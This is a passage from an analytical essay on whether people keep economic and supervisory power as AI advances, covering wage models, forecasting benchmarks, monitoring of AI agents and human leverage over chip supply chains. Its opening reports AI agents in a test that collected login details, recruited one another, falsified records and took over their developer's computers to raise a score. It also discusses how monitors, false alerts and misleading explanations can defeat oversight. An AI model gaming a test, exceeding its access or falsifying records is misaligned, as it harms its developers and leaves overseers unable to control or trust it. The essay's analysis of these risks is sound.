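But anyone who accepts this reading has to explain why OpenAI let the tests continue after the warnings in May and June, and why another company had to end the attack. "Every one" can also only mean every known one. The absence of larger ambitions is weaker evidence than it sounds, because METR's agreement with OpenAI did not cover whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. Anthropic has separately described cases in which models acted against users' instructions for reasons of their own, such as protecting another model. The agents in July collected login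 details, recruited one another, falsified records and took control of their developer's computers, all for the sake of a test score, and an agent that wanted lasting power could begin in much the same way.

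## Whether people would keep paid work

Even if no AI system tried to take power from people, employers could displace them by paying for AI instead of staff. Supporters of the niche argument think employers will still have reasons to pay people. They often appeal to comparative advantage, an idea economists first used to explain trade between countries.

### Why some task is left for everyone

Suppose an AI system can do 100 units of research or 10 units of care in an hour, while a person can do 1 unit of either. The AI is better at both, but it gives up 10 units of research for each unit of care it provides, while the person gives up only 1. The person therefore has a comparative advantage in care. An hour of her care frees a tenth of an hour of the AI's time, in which it does 10 more units of research, whereas she would add only 1 by doing research herself.

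In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024), the economics writer Noah Smith accepts that AI may become better than people at every task, but still thinks it possible, perhaps even likely, that most people will have well-paid jobs. In his example, a certain amount of computing power could do $1,000 worth of medicine or $2,000 worth of engineering, and a human doctor could do $200 worth of medicine in the same time. The computing power is used for engineering, where it produces more value, and the doctor still treats patients.

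The same arithmetic limits her pay. An hour of her care replaces a tenth of an AI hour, so nobody will pay her more than that tenth would cost. She can earn up to $100 an hour if AI time costs $1,000 an hour, but only up to ten cents if it costs $1, even though she is just as skilled. *Why I'm Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* argues that comparative advantage doesn't determine how high wages will be, how many jobs there will be or who will gain.

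Her pay therefore depends on whether computing power stays scarce. Smith thinks it may, because chips will always be limited and every hour of AI time will have some other use. As AI makes society richer, people will pay more for the most valuable things it does, so it will cost more to divert AI to anything else. When Smith republished the essay in 2026, he stressed that he had said only that good jobs were possible. Those jobs depend on limits that apply to AI and not to people, and he wants laws to stop data centres from taking too much of the land and energy that people need.

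Most jobs also use resources that AI could use better. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies* gives the example of surgery, where few patients would choose a human surgeon if an AI had a higher success rate. Even when the quality is equal, a slower worker occupies equipment and space for longer. Suppose care requires a room that costs $50 an hour. If the AI needs six minutes per unit of care and a person needs an hour, the room costs $5 for the AI and $50 for the person.

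| Price of an AI hour | Most an hour of human care can earn | The same, if care needs the room |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $100 | $55 |
| $100 | $10 | −$35 |
| $1 | $0.10 | −$44.90 |

Once AI time costs less than $450 an hour, the clinic would lose money even if the person worked for nothing. So the principle guarantees her a task only if she uses up nothing valuable while doing it.

### Whether the wage would buy food

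Matthew Barnett argues in Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* that people might be able to find work but not live on it. He guesses that there is a one-in-three chance of wages falling below subsistence by 2045, and a two-in-three chance within a century. He starts from a standard formula for an economy's output:

Y = A L^a K^b

Y is output, A is the level of technology, L is labour and K is capital, such as factories and roads. In a competitive market, the wage equals what one more worker adds to output, which is aAL^(a−1)K^b. Since a is below 1, adding workers lowers the wage unless capital or technology grows too.

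Suppose a is 0.6 and AI systems make the workforce 100 times as large. If nothing else changes, the wage falls by 84%. If capital also grows 100-fold, the bottleneck becomes something nobody can make more of, such as land. With b at 0.3, the wage still falls by 37%, and technology would have to improve by 58% to offset the fall. Barnett thinks technology could stay ahead for many years, but not forever. Even 1% growth a year would multiply productivity by about 10^129 in 30,000 years, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

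In an economy without AI, wages can't stay below subsistence for long, because workers starve and the survivors become scarce enough to earn more. AI workers need electricity instead of food, so their running costs set the floor on wages instead. Suppose energy is the only scarce resource, and food costs the same per unit of energy as electricity. A person uses about 100 watts, or 2.4 kilowatt-hours a day. In the earlier example, eight hours of a carer's work save 0.8 hours of AI time. If the AI draws one kilowatt, that saves 0.8 kilowatt-hours, enough to buy a third of her food. She can feed herself only if the AI draws at least three kilowatts. In reality, growing food takes far more energy than the food contains, which worsens her position, but AI also needs expensive chips, so the AI time she saves is worth more than its electricity.

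The economics blogger Maxwell Tabarrok objects that Barnett's formula treats each AI system as one more person. If AI is 1,000 times as good as people at programming but only twice as good at economics, it can specialise in programming, and people will produce more when there is more AI. But he admits that the price of what people make could fall faster than their output rises. His worst case is a fairly expensive robot with roughly human abilities, which would replace many workers without making society much richer.

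People could also live well on very low wages if they had other income. *Life after work* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025), published by an automation company, predicts that wages will collapse while living standards rise sharply, because people also earn income from investments. Smith expects most governments to step in before AI prices people out of food and energy. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies* replies that this is a political argument, not an economic one. The reply is right, and it means that people's income would depend on their keeping political control, which the niche argument was supposed to explain.

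### What happened to the horses

Horses had a comparative advantage in pulling things, but engines still replaced them. According to Smith, horses needed city land for stables and people's time for their care, and both had more profitable uses. By Our World in Data's count, the number of horses has fallen by about 40% worldwide since 1890, and by about 90% in Europe.

Tabarrok gives several reasons why people may do better than horses did. Engines beat horses by a similar margin at every task, which left horses little room to specialise. Farmers can gain from tractors by driving them, but horses can't. People also own the machines and decide how to spend the proceeds, and they may choose things that other people make. Tabarrok adds that low-skilled workers' incomes have risen over the past three centuries, even though trade and population growth exposed them to competition from many millions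 of more skilled workers.

But those competitors arrived slowly, and they needed food and housing too. One of Tabarrok's critics estimates that a new human worker takes about 20 years and several hundred thousand dollars to raise, while a new AI worker takes about 20 minutes to start. If an extra AI costs less than the food and housing of the person it would work beside, employers have no reason to employ the person. Doing well at first is also poor evidence that workers' jobs are safe. Horses did well in the first decades of the railways, when there was more to haul to and from the stations, and lost their work only when engines became small enough for roads and fields.

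The most important difference between horses and people is that people own things. A horse without work depended on its owner, whereas a person with shares in a chip company can live on the dividends. Ownership is a reason to expect owners to be comfortable whether or not they have jobs, but it doesn't help people who own only their ability to work.

### When wages collapse

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, model the path from partial to full automation. They divide all work into tasks and rank these by how much computation a machine needs to do them. People can do every task, while machines can do only those up to a certain point in the ranking, which rises over time. The economy needs all the tasks, and more of one is a poor substitute for another. Because the tasks include physical work, full automation in the model goes beyond human-level AI.

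At first, automation raises wages. People can concentrate on fewer tasks, and their work becomes more valuable because machines do so much of everything else. Later, too many people crowd into too few tasks. Eventually some have to work on tasks that machines also do, and from then on a worker earns only what an equivalent machine would. In one of Korinek and Suh's examples, capital is ten times as plentiful as labour. If the wage without automation is 1, their formula gives the following results.

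| Share of tasks machines can do | Wage |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 |
| 50% | 2.4 |
| 83% | 6.7 |
| 87% | 4.4 |
| 91% or more | 1.0 |

The collapse in wages starts while people still have a sixth of all tasks to themselves, and ends while they still have 9%. A lasting niche can therefore keep wages high only if it is large compared with the number of people looking for work.

The table holds capital fixed. In practice, automation makes investment more profitable, and the machines this investment adds make the remaining human tasks more valuable again. Korinek and Suh describe this as a race between automation and investment. With their illustrative numbers, wages keep growing as long as the share of tasks left to people shrinks by less than 18% a year.

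They simulate four scenarios. If the share of tasks left to people shrinks by 1% a year, as in their version of business as usual, output and wages both keep rising. If machines take over every task within 20 years, wages rise slightly, then collapse before the takeover is complete. If it takes five years, wages collapse after about three. In the fourth scenario, machines quickly take over many tasks, but a long tail of harder ones remains. Wages collapse, then start to recover around the ninth year, once investment has caught up.

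Two additions to the model have opposite effects on wages. If production needs something in fixed supply, such as minerals, investment eventually stalls and wages fall to the machine level, even if some tasks always remain for people. If AI also speeds up research, all incomes, including wages, can rise, though Korinek and Suh expect fixed resources to eventually hold back research too.

### Work that growth does not need

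Restrepo's *We Won't be Missed* (2025) examines what happens after AI can do all work, if computing power keeps growing without limit. He distinguishes bottleneck work, which growth depends on, from supplementary work, which growth can continue without. His examples of bottleneck work include producing energy, delivering goods and advancing science. Supplementary work might include crafts, hospitality and perhaps academic economics.

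Restrepo proves that AI will eventually do all the bottleneck work, though people may work alongside it. If people alone produced energy, for instance, its supply would stay fixed while everything else grew, and the shortage would become so costly that somebody would use AI to produce it too. This happens even if people have a comparative advantage in producing it. People can keep all the supplementary work, but only while they charge less for it than the computing power that could replace them would cost.

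As in the care example, wages can't rise above the value of a tenth of an AI hour. In Restrepo's model, this ceiling doesn't fall to zero as computing power grows, because each extra unit adds the same amount to output. It also doesn't fall if AI becomes more efficient at everything in the same proportion, because replacing a person then takes less computing power, but each unit produces more.

Wages stop growing with the economy, though. For example, if a thousand carers produce as much value as 100 AI systems, they earn 10% of all income when there are 900 such systems, but only 0.1% when there are 99,900, even though their pay is the same. As the number of systems grows, labour's share approaches zero and almost all income goes to the owners of computing power.

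Restrepo also proves that total wages will be at least as high as before AI. He reasons that people could always set up a zone without AI and work as they used to, so in an efficient market they must earn at least as much outside it. The proof assumes that computing power and human skill are the only scarce resources. If the zone's residents had to outbid data centres for land, they could end up poorer, as Barnett argues. The proof also compares wages only with those in an economy without AI, so wages could still rise a long way and then fall back, as they do in Korinek and Suh's table. It covers total wages, not those of each profession.

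People would keep more of the income if some necessary tasks stayed too expensive to automate. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) applies this to physical work. Moving around and handling objects feel easy to people but can take machines enormous amounts of computation. If computing power stops growing before automating such work becomes affordable, people keep the work and a share of income.

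Economists call such tasks weak links because they hold back everything that depends on them. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, fit a model with weak links to American data. According to Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), they attribute around half of past growth to automation but expect weak links to slow the gains from AI. Software makes up about 2% of the American economy, so if nothing can replace the other 98%, even unlimited software would make the country only about 2% richer. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, contrasts AI executives, who expect large effects within decades or even years, with economists who forecast only 4% higher output by 2040.

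Weak links are good for wages because scarce work is well paid. But the forecasts assume that people will remain necessary for many tasks, and human-level AI could by definition do most of the mental ones. Wages would then depend mainly on physical work, and only for as long as robots worked poorly or were expensive. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, also warns that weak links may delay the benefits of AI while bringing its dangers sooner, because someone who uses AI to break one link, such as the financial system, can do enormous damage.

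### When customers want a person

Some work may stay with people because customers value having a person do it, however good the machine is. In *What will be scarce?*, the economist Alex Imas calls this work the relational sector and includes teaching, nursing, therapy, hospitality and the arts. Starbucks tried to run its cafes with fewer workers and more automation, decided this was a mistake, and is now hiring more baristas per store.

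Imas expects this sector to grow because people spend more on it as they get richer. The richest fifth of American households spend 4.3 times as much as the poorest fifth overall, but the gap is much larger for restaurants, entertainment and education. He also ran an experiment in which people bid for art prints. Being the only copy added 44% to the value of a print by a human artist, but only 21% to one made with AI. This supports his view that people see AI products as easy to reproduce, though an experiment on art prints may be weak evidence about work such as nursing.

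Philip Trammell shows in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026) that even a mild taste for human work could keep labour's share of income high. In his example, a consumer can get at most 10 units of satisfaction from machine-made goods and at most 1 from human services. Her satisfaction is 10(1 − e^(−K)) from a quantity K of machine-made goods and 1 − e^(−L) from a quantity L of human services. L stays at 1 because the number of people doesn't grow. When K is also 1, she spends 9% of her budget on human services. When K is 5 she spends 52%, and when K is 10 she spends 99%, because by then another machine-made good is worth almost nothing to her.

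Trammell doubts that this will happen. Many other things will stay scarce too, such as natural beaches, and people could spend without limit on some things, such as weapons or a longer life. Human services also take up the customer's time, so if machines made entertainment far better than any concert, people might not go to the concert even if it were free. Arts, entertainment and recreation make up only 1.1% of the American economy, and wages account for about half of that. Whatever pay remains could also go mostly to a few stars.

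Restrepo questions the preference for human workers, asking whether parents would keep a sick child away from a much better AI doctor because it lacked "the human touch". Korinek and Suh use the term "nostalgic jobs" for work that society reserves for people, such as that of priests, judges and lawmakers. They find that enough of these jobs could keep wages growing even after machines could do everything. But the economy would give up a growing share of what it could have produced, eventually almost all of it. They also suggest that people may find it hard to defend human judges once AI judges are clearly fairer.

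Imas accepts that labour's share of income may fall, and expects only that it will remain substantial. He is more worried about poorer countries, whose economies depend on making standard goods for rich ones. His argument is stronger than the one from comparative advantage, because cheaper AI makes human service more valuable instead of less. But service workers need customers with money, so most people could live by such work only if the owners of AI spent heavily on it, or if ownership were widespread. Even if musicians and nurses were well paid, they might have no say over AI.

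### American jobs in late 2026

So far, AI has not caused mass unemployment in the United States. The unemployment rate fell to 4.0% in November 2026, as Rainey (2026) reports in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*. The rate fell because people left the labour force, which shrank by about 178,000 that month and by a million over the year. Employers cut 6,000 jobs, although economists had expected them to add 90,000. PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) also reports that revisions removed 78,000 jobs from the figures for September and October. Hourly wages rose by 3% over the year while prices rose by 3.7%, so workers could buy slightly less.

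Economists disagree about what these figures mean. Rainey quotes one who called the report "awesomely strong", because an economy can't add many more jobs when nearly everyone who wants one has one. If he is right, the lack of new jobs reflects a shortage of workers, which is the opposite of what people fear from AI. But that would make it hard to explain why wages didn't keep up with prices.

The figures also don't show how many jobs AI has eliminated or created. Rainey credits investment in AI with helping manufacturers add 13,000 jobs in November. Counting the layoffs that companies blame on AI would not show how many jobs it has eliminated, because companies may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway. The count would also miss jobs lost when companies use AI to avoid hiring graduates, since that involves no layoffs.

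Labour's share of income is more directly relevant to the pessimists' forecast. Tabarrok points out that workers have received 50–60% of output for at least 200 years, although machines have taken over almost all the tasks that people did in 1800. A lasting fall far below that range would fit Restrepo's model. But the share can also fall because profits or rents rise for reasons unrelated to AI.

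None of this can settle the argument yet, because the two sides disagree mainly about what happens when machines can do nearly everything, and today's AI can't. Smith, Barnett and Jones could all accept low unemployment in 2026. A falling labour share wouldn't show which side is right either, since Imas and Restrepo both allow for one without expecting people to run out of work. A rapid rise in wages could even mislead. In Korinek and Suh's example, wages keep rising until machines can do five-sixths of all tasks.

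## Whether people would keep the job of supervising AI

Unlike a barista or a musician, a person whose job is to supervise AI can stop it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect more such jobs and explain why in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published in April 2025 by the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech centre at Columbia University.

### The argument for normal technology

A "normal" technology, in their sense, can still be important. They compare AI to electricity, which changed almost everything but took decades. Their argument about control has five steps.

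1. The danger comes from an AI system's power, meaning its ability to change the world around it, and not from its intelligence.
2. People get their power from tools, and AI is one of those tools. The right comparison is therefore between AI alone and people using AI.
3. People can limit a capable system's power without first giving it good goals.
4. Companies will want such limits, because poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be good business.
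5. As AI takes over other tasks, more and more human work will consist of specifying what AI should do and supervising it.

Narayanan and Kapoor would rather keep a capable AI system from gaining power than concentrate on its goals. For example, a program might be brilliant at choosing investments but have no authority to move money. Many people who fear losing control concentrate on a system's goals because they assume that a capable enough system will gain power whatever anyone does.

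They also point out that work has changed this much before. Most jobs were manual before the Industrial Revolution, whereas factory workers now spend much of their time monitoring assembly lines, programming robots and dealing with breakdowns. AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), the text of a conference talk by Narayanan, applies the idea to software. He estimates that writing and debugging code was about a third of a software engineer's work, and that the rest was deciding what to build and understanding the result well enough to take responsibility for it. He compares the engineer of the future to a crane operator, who controls the machine that does the lifting.

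### People with AI against AI alone

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to the essay, objects that the comparison in the second step is true almost by definition. If people with AI are the standard, every improvement in AI also counts as an improvement in people, even if the people contribute nothing.

That happened in chess. After the world champion Garry Kasparov lost to a computer in 1997, he promoted games between teams of one person and one computer, and argued for years that such teams beat any computer alone. By about 2013, according to the reply, the person had stopped being useful. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that people can hardly improve on a chess program, but think chess is unusual because speed matters so much in it. According to the reply, speed wasn't the obstacle in predicting the shapes of proteins, where people had stalled at about 40% accuracy and DeepMind's AlphaFold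 reached about 90%. This is a good counterexample, though biologists use AlphaFold as a tool, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect.

They made two predictions that would count against their view if they turned out wrong. The first is that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple software, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. The second is that AI will not meaningfully outperform them at persuading people to act against their own interests. They think chance limits how well anyone can forecast such events, and that the best people are already close to that limit. If so, AI could catch up with people at forecasting but never get far ahead.

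### Forecasting

ForecastBench is an ongoing test that compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting events. It generates some questions automatically from data such as share prices and takes the rest from prediction platforms, where they often concern one-off events.

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. If the top system, from Cassi AI, were exactly as accurate as the superforecasters, chance would still produce a gap at least as large as the observed one 41% of the time. For systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure was between 14% and 16%. The 95% confidence intervals of many systems overlapped substantially, so the institute concluded that the results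 fit parity better than outperformance. On the platform questions alone, Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast.

The human forecasts date from 2024. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters also rarely updated their forecasts and worked largely alone, although teams do better than individuals. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the result, but the institute agrees that its statistical method for linking the 2024 forecasts to the present gets less reliable over time. The institute planned to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026.

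Good Judgment also suspects some systems of copying market prices. In earlier ForecastBench results, the forecasts of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it had been shown. A system that copies prices can be as accurate as the people whose bets set them, but it couldn't replace those people because it depends on their bets.

Each season, the forecasting platform Metaculus has a team of ten professionals answer the same questions as the bots, which avoids the problem of old forecasts. A score of zero would mean the best ten bots, working as a team, did as well as the professionals.

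| Season | Bots' score against professionals | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |

Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the bots' score rose to −0.26 in the summer. Luck alone could easily produce a gap that small (p = 0.935). Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

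These results refute the view that the best human forecasters have a clear lead, but they don't refute Narayanan and Kapoor, who predicted only that AI would not meaningfully outperform people. *AI is Not Normal Technology* says this prediction is already on its way to being falsified, partly because a trend line pointed to parity by mid-2027. Parity seems to have arrived roughly a year early, but Narayanan and Kapoor should also expect parity if people are close to the limit of forecasting accuracy. Their prediction would be wrong if AI kept improving until it forecast much better than the professionals. Both tests also cover much more than geopolitics.

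Election forecasts may still have room to improve. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) compares superforecasters with a prediction market on 16 races. It uses the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the forecast and what happened, so lower is better. In Iowa, the superforecasters gave the eventual winner a 52% chance, for a score of (1 − 0.52)², or 0.23. The market gave him 43%, for a score of 0.32. Depending on the result of one undecided race, the superforecasters' average is either 0.086 or 0.108, and the market's is 0.101 or 0.130. Sixteen races is a small sample, and the comparison included no AI. But if forecasters can beat the market's prices, a system that relies on those prices hasn't reached the limit of accuracy either.

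Even if AI only matches people at forecasting, the argument that people would keep supervising it is weaker, because a supervisor who is no more accurate than the system has little reason to overrule it. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) writes that top forecasters use AI to find information and supplement their own analysis. He is a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, and a year earlier he had thought that AI couldn't compete. If Metaculus's professionals used AI too, the summer result compares people using AI with AI alone, and the people added almost nothing. Narayanan and Kapoor could then be right in their prediction but wrong to conclude from it that people would keep the job of supervising AI. People could still help if they make different mistakes from the AI, because averaging two equally good forecasts would cancel some of the errors.

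Supervisors also need conditional forecasts, which these tests mostly leave out. Someone deciding whether to approve an AI system's plan has to ask what would happen if they did. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, thinks AI now equals or beats the best people on traditional questions, but he lists conditional forecasts as an open problem. An example is forecasting how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash.

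### Persuasion

A system that could talk its supervisors into anything would make supervision pointless. Narayanan and Kapoor complain that participants in persuasion tests often have little or nothing to lose by being persuaded. In one set of tests, some participants only had to say whether they believed a claim, and others were asked to give a £20 bonus to charity, which people often do willingly.

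Against them, *AI is Not Normal Technology* cites a 2025 trial in which GPT-4 was usually more persuasive than people in one-to-one debates when it could tailor its arguments to the listener. But participants lose nothing by changing their minds in a debate, so this barely tests the prediction. The reply also mentions people who died by suicide after conversations with chatbots. These deaths are a serious concern, but they can't show whether AI is more persuasive than a trained person. A fair test would put participants' own money at stake and compare AI with, say, professional negotiators.

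Even if the prediction is right, a system could still get an engineer to approve a dangerous change just by misleading her about what the change does. If the explanation convinces her, she won't think she is acting against her own interests.

### Limits that don't depend on good goals

Narayanan and Kapoor prefer methods from engineering and computer security to having a person approve every action. They expect that the person would end up approving actions without checking them, or that the arrangement would lose out to a cheaper and less safe one. The methods they prefer include giving a system only the access it needs, making its actions reversible, and stopping it automatically when it crosses a threshold. An agent that pays a company's bills, for example, might have access to one account, a daily spending limit, and a day's delay in which staff can cancel any payment. People would then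 review only the unusual cases.

This saves a lot of work, but it depends on how well the monitor picks out those cases. Suppose agents take 10,000 actions a day, of which ten are harmful. A monitor that catches 90% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of the others will raise about 109 alerts, only nine of them real. A person who sees eleven false alerts out of every twelve may start to dismiss them all. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a similar problem with a hospital program for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts.

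In September 2025, the newsletter AI as Normal Technology said that controlling AI without aligning it "doesn't even seem particularly hard". OpenAI's experience in July 2026 makes this look too optimistic. The company had programs that could probably have raised the alarm before its agents broke into Hugging Face, but it hadn't switched them on. This is better evidence that people can build such controls than that companies will use them.

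The incident also weakens their argument that a system has to prove itself on unimportant tasks before anyone trusts it with important ones. They say that if a robot sent to fetch paperclips stole them from the shop, its owners would shut it down and redesign it. But OpenAI's agents did their damage during a test, before anyone had trusted them with an important task.

### Whether companies would pay for supervision

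Narayanan and Kapoor's best evidence that safety is good for business comes from self-driving cars, where they think it helped decide which companies succeeded. Waymo has a reputation for caution and leads the industry in safety. Cruise, a more aggressive competitor, lost its licence and fell behind. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which was notoriously lax about safety.

They admit that social media went differently. If a car hits someone, everybody knows whose car it was, but it is very hard to show that a company's recommendation program caused a particular harm.

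Suppose supervising its agents costs a company $200,000 a year and cuts the yearly chance of a serious accident from 2% to 1%. If an accident would cost the company $5 million, supervision saves it $50,000 a year on average, so it isn't worth the money. If the accident does $50 million in damage and the company has to pay for all of it, supervision saves $500,000 a year and is well worth the money. Whether supervision is worthwhile for the company therefore depends on whether courts and regulators can trace the damage and make the company pay.

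Competition can also make supervision more expensive, because a company that waits for its reviewers may lose customers to one that doesn't. *AI is Not Normal Technology* adds that some people at leading AI companies think the world will be safest if they reach superintelligence first, so concern for safety can lead them to hurry. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that companies raced to cut corners long before AI, and that regulation ended such races in industries such as meatpacking and steamboats. But they accept that regulation is slow, and they leave out military AI, which they think needs a separate analysis.

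For now, companies have a commercial reason to keep supervisors, because AI agents are unreliable. An agent that succeeds at 70% of tasks may always succeed at the same 70%, so a company can safely give it those. But if it may fail unpredictably on any task three times in ten, somebody has to check all its work. Narayanan's team found that over about two years, agents' accuracy rose sharply while their reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. The commercial case for supervision will weaken as reliability improves, even though a rare failure could still be disastrous.

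### When reviewers can't keep up

Anthropic reports that human review of code has become a bottleneck. An engineer who spent an hour a day reviewing colleagues' code in 2024 would need the whole working day to review eight times as much with the same care.

The company has responded by giving part of the job to AI. An automated Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change. Anthropic tested this reviewer on the company's past work and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai, all of which human engineers had missed. The reviewer is therefore useful, but it would have missed the other two-thirds.

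People can sometimes check an AI's work without reading all of it. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do this. Even if careful checking took a tenth as long, it would take almost five months. Counting the errors before and after is much quicker and shows that the fixes worked, but not whether they introduced an unnoticed security flaw.

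Anthropic's staff have also corrected Claude or taken over from it less and less often over the past year. The company treats this as a sign that Claude is improving, which is probably right. But staff would also step in less often if they had stopped looking as closely, so the decline can't show how well they supervise.

Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, studied supervision in a computational biology laboratory. They warn that agents work quickly and across many systems, so a small mistake can spread through all the later work. For example, if an agent mislabels some samples at the start, every later table and chart will reflect the mistake, and a biologist who checks only the final chart will see nothing wrong. Passi and Singh discuss monitoring and steering agents while they work, as well as auditing the results afterwards. Supervising agents during the work makes errors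 easier to catch early but takes more of the supervisor's time.

Supervisors may also lose the skill they need. In the AI as Normal Technology talk, Narayanan warns of a "dependence spiral", in which people use AI for tasks they haven't mastered and lose what little skill they had. He spends about ten hours a week learning new subjects and ways of working. A professor can set aside that time, but a company under pressure to cut costs may not pay its staff to practise work that AI already does.

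### Whether AI could supervise AI

In *AI is not a normal technology*, the pseudonymous blogger theahura (2026) asks why AI couldn't manage other AI systems too. Companies could pay managers to record themselves at work, and could then train the next model on the recordings.

*AI Links, 7/18/2026* (Kling, 2026) quotes an interview in which Narayanan says that AI will do every task people can specify precisely. In his view, people will keep the rest, such as working out what to do next, because nobody can foresee everything that might go wrong. This is a good reason not to rely on one system for everything, but it doesn't show that a person would handle a surprise better than a second AI system.

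He also argues that people should refuse to hand over certain decisions, even to a system that could make them well. He thinks scientists who let AI review their papers give up control over the direction of research. He also thinks it would be a catastrophe for human dignity and democracy if AI systems owned companies and hired and fired people, even if the systems were aligned. He expects that preventing this will take policy and politics. On this view, market forces won't be enough to keep people in the job of supervising AI, so people will have to insist on keeping it.

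### If AI improves itself

Narayanan and Kapoor say little about self-improvement in the original essay. In their September 2025 reply, they say they don't expect it to lead to superintelligence, because many of the limits on AI's power, such as the length of drug trials, are outside the system. But in a footnote they acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if recursive self-improvement is achieved. In July 2026, Narayanan said the framework was correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as one caused by self-improvement.

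Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan have since announced a new organisation that will, among other things, measure progress towards self-improvement (*The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, 2026). They still expect the speed of human and organisational change to set the pace at which AI transforms society.

Even if these limits slow AI's effects on society, supervisors may not keep up, because a system can get better at hacking or at writing misleading explanations without waiting for slow processes such as drug trials. Institutions that are slow to change may even make things worse if they include the ones responsible for supervision.

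Anthropic also expects people to move into supervision if AI becomes able to build its own successors. They would mostly check the work of an expanding "virtual lab" run by AI. The lab could grow as fast as its supply of computing power, while the number of people able to check its work would grow much more slowly. Anthropic says that misalignment could become more frequent and less understood as models build their successors, and that people may not be able to build the tools needed to detect this.

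## Whether being needed keeps people in control

People who can't check an AI system's work might still be able to stop it by refusing to do the work it depends on. AI needs chips, power stations, mines and repairs, and all of these need human workers. If all those workers walked out, the machines would eventually stop.

### From the mine to the data centre

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a discussion with the journalist Timothy B. Lee, Ajeya Cotra of METR guesses that it takes tens of millions of people to sustain today's AI systems.

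People are still indispensable at every stage of making and housing the chips that AI runs on, and few of them work in data centres. A chip begins as very pure quartz from specialised mines. Factories turn the quartz into silicon wafers, and other factories etch circuits into them. Builders put up a hall for the finished chips and connect it to a power supply.

| Stage | Work that needs people |
|---|---|
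| Mining | Standing by at each mine for the few tasks machines can't do |
| Making chips | Adjusting and repairing machines, often using knowledge that nobody has written down |
| Building and wiring | Climbing poles and moving through crawl spaces to connect cables |
| Power | Building and maintaining power stations |

Chip workers may be the hardest to replace. Timothy Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears but leaves the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of people in Taiwan each know details such as which settings keep a particular machine working.

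But a strike by chip workers would take years to have its full effect. If chips last five years and a fifth of them wear out each year, four-fifths would still be running a year after all the chip factories stopped. Power station workers could stop a data centre within days, once its backup generators ran out of fuel, but they might also cut off homes and hospitals. People may also come to depend on the machines. Stiennon (2026), who used to work at OpenAI, imagines AI growing food and managing transport. Leverage depends on which side can hold out longer, and in that world people could run out of food long before the machines ran out of chips.

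### How long machines will need human hands

Cotra calls an AI population self-sufficient if it could go on making copies of itself indefinitely after every person had died. In January 2026 she thought such a population might exist within five years and more likely than not would exist within ten. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he thinks there is a 10–20% chance that one will never exist.

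They disagree mainly about robots. Six years before the discussion, Lee wrote that small delivery robots seemed about to appear on pavements everywhere. The company that makes them has grown a lot, but they still aren't everywhere. He thinks humanoid robots lack the fine touch of a human hand. He thinks they must also become cheap and easy to repair, because a robot that goes back to the factory every week with a worn elbow motor isn't worth buying. Even after somebody builds a good prototype, he expects it to take 10 to 20 years to produce hundreds of millions of affordable robots.

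Cotra suspects that software limits robots more than their bodies do, and that better AI would therefore make existing bodies far more useful. She expects companies to train AI on chip workers' unwritten knowledge because it would be profitable. She also thinks very advanced AI might not need humanoid robots if it could invent tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves.

Production figures give some support to both sides. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* estimates that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025 and that output was doubling every six months. If that continued, they would make about 64,000 in 2026 and more than 10 million in 2030. But Epoch AI warns that this growth starts from a tiny and unusual base, and robots can replace people only if they can do useful work. Manufacturers also made 570,000 robotic arms, but output of those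 doubles only every eight years.

People could lose their leverage well before robots can do everything better. In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra describes three milestones for any industry. AI reaches adequacy when machines could barely keep the industry going without people. It reaches parity when removing the AI would slow the industry more than removing the people would. It reaches supremacy when removing the people would speed the industry up. No major industry has reached even adequacy. Even the best tractors, for example, would stand idle if nobody could do farm work.

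Adequacy is the milestone that matters most for a strike, because after it a complete walkout no longer stops production but only slows it. Whoever directs the machines can then use the remaining output to build more robots.

### The industrial explosion

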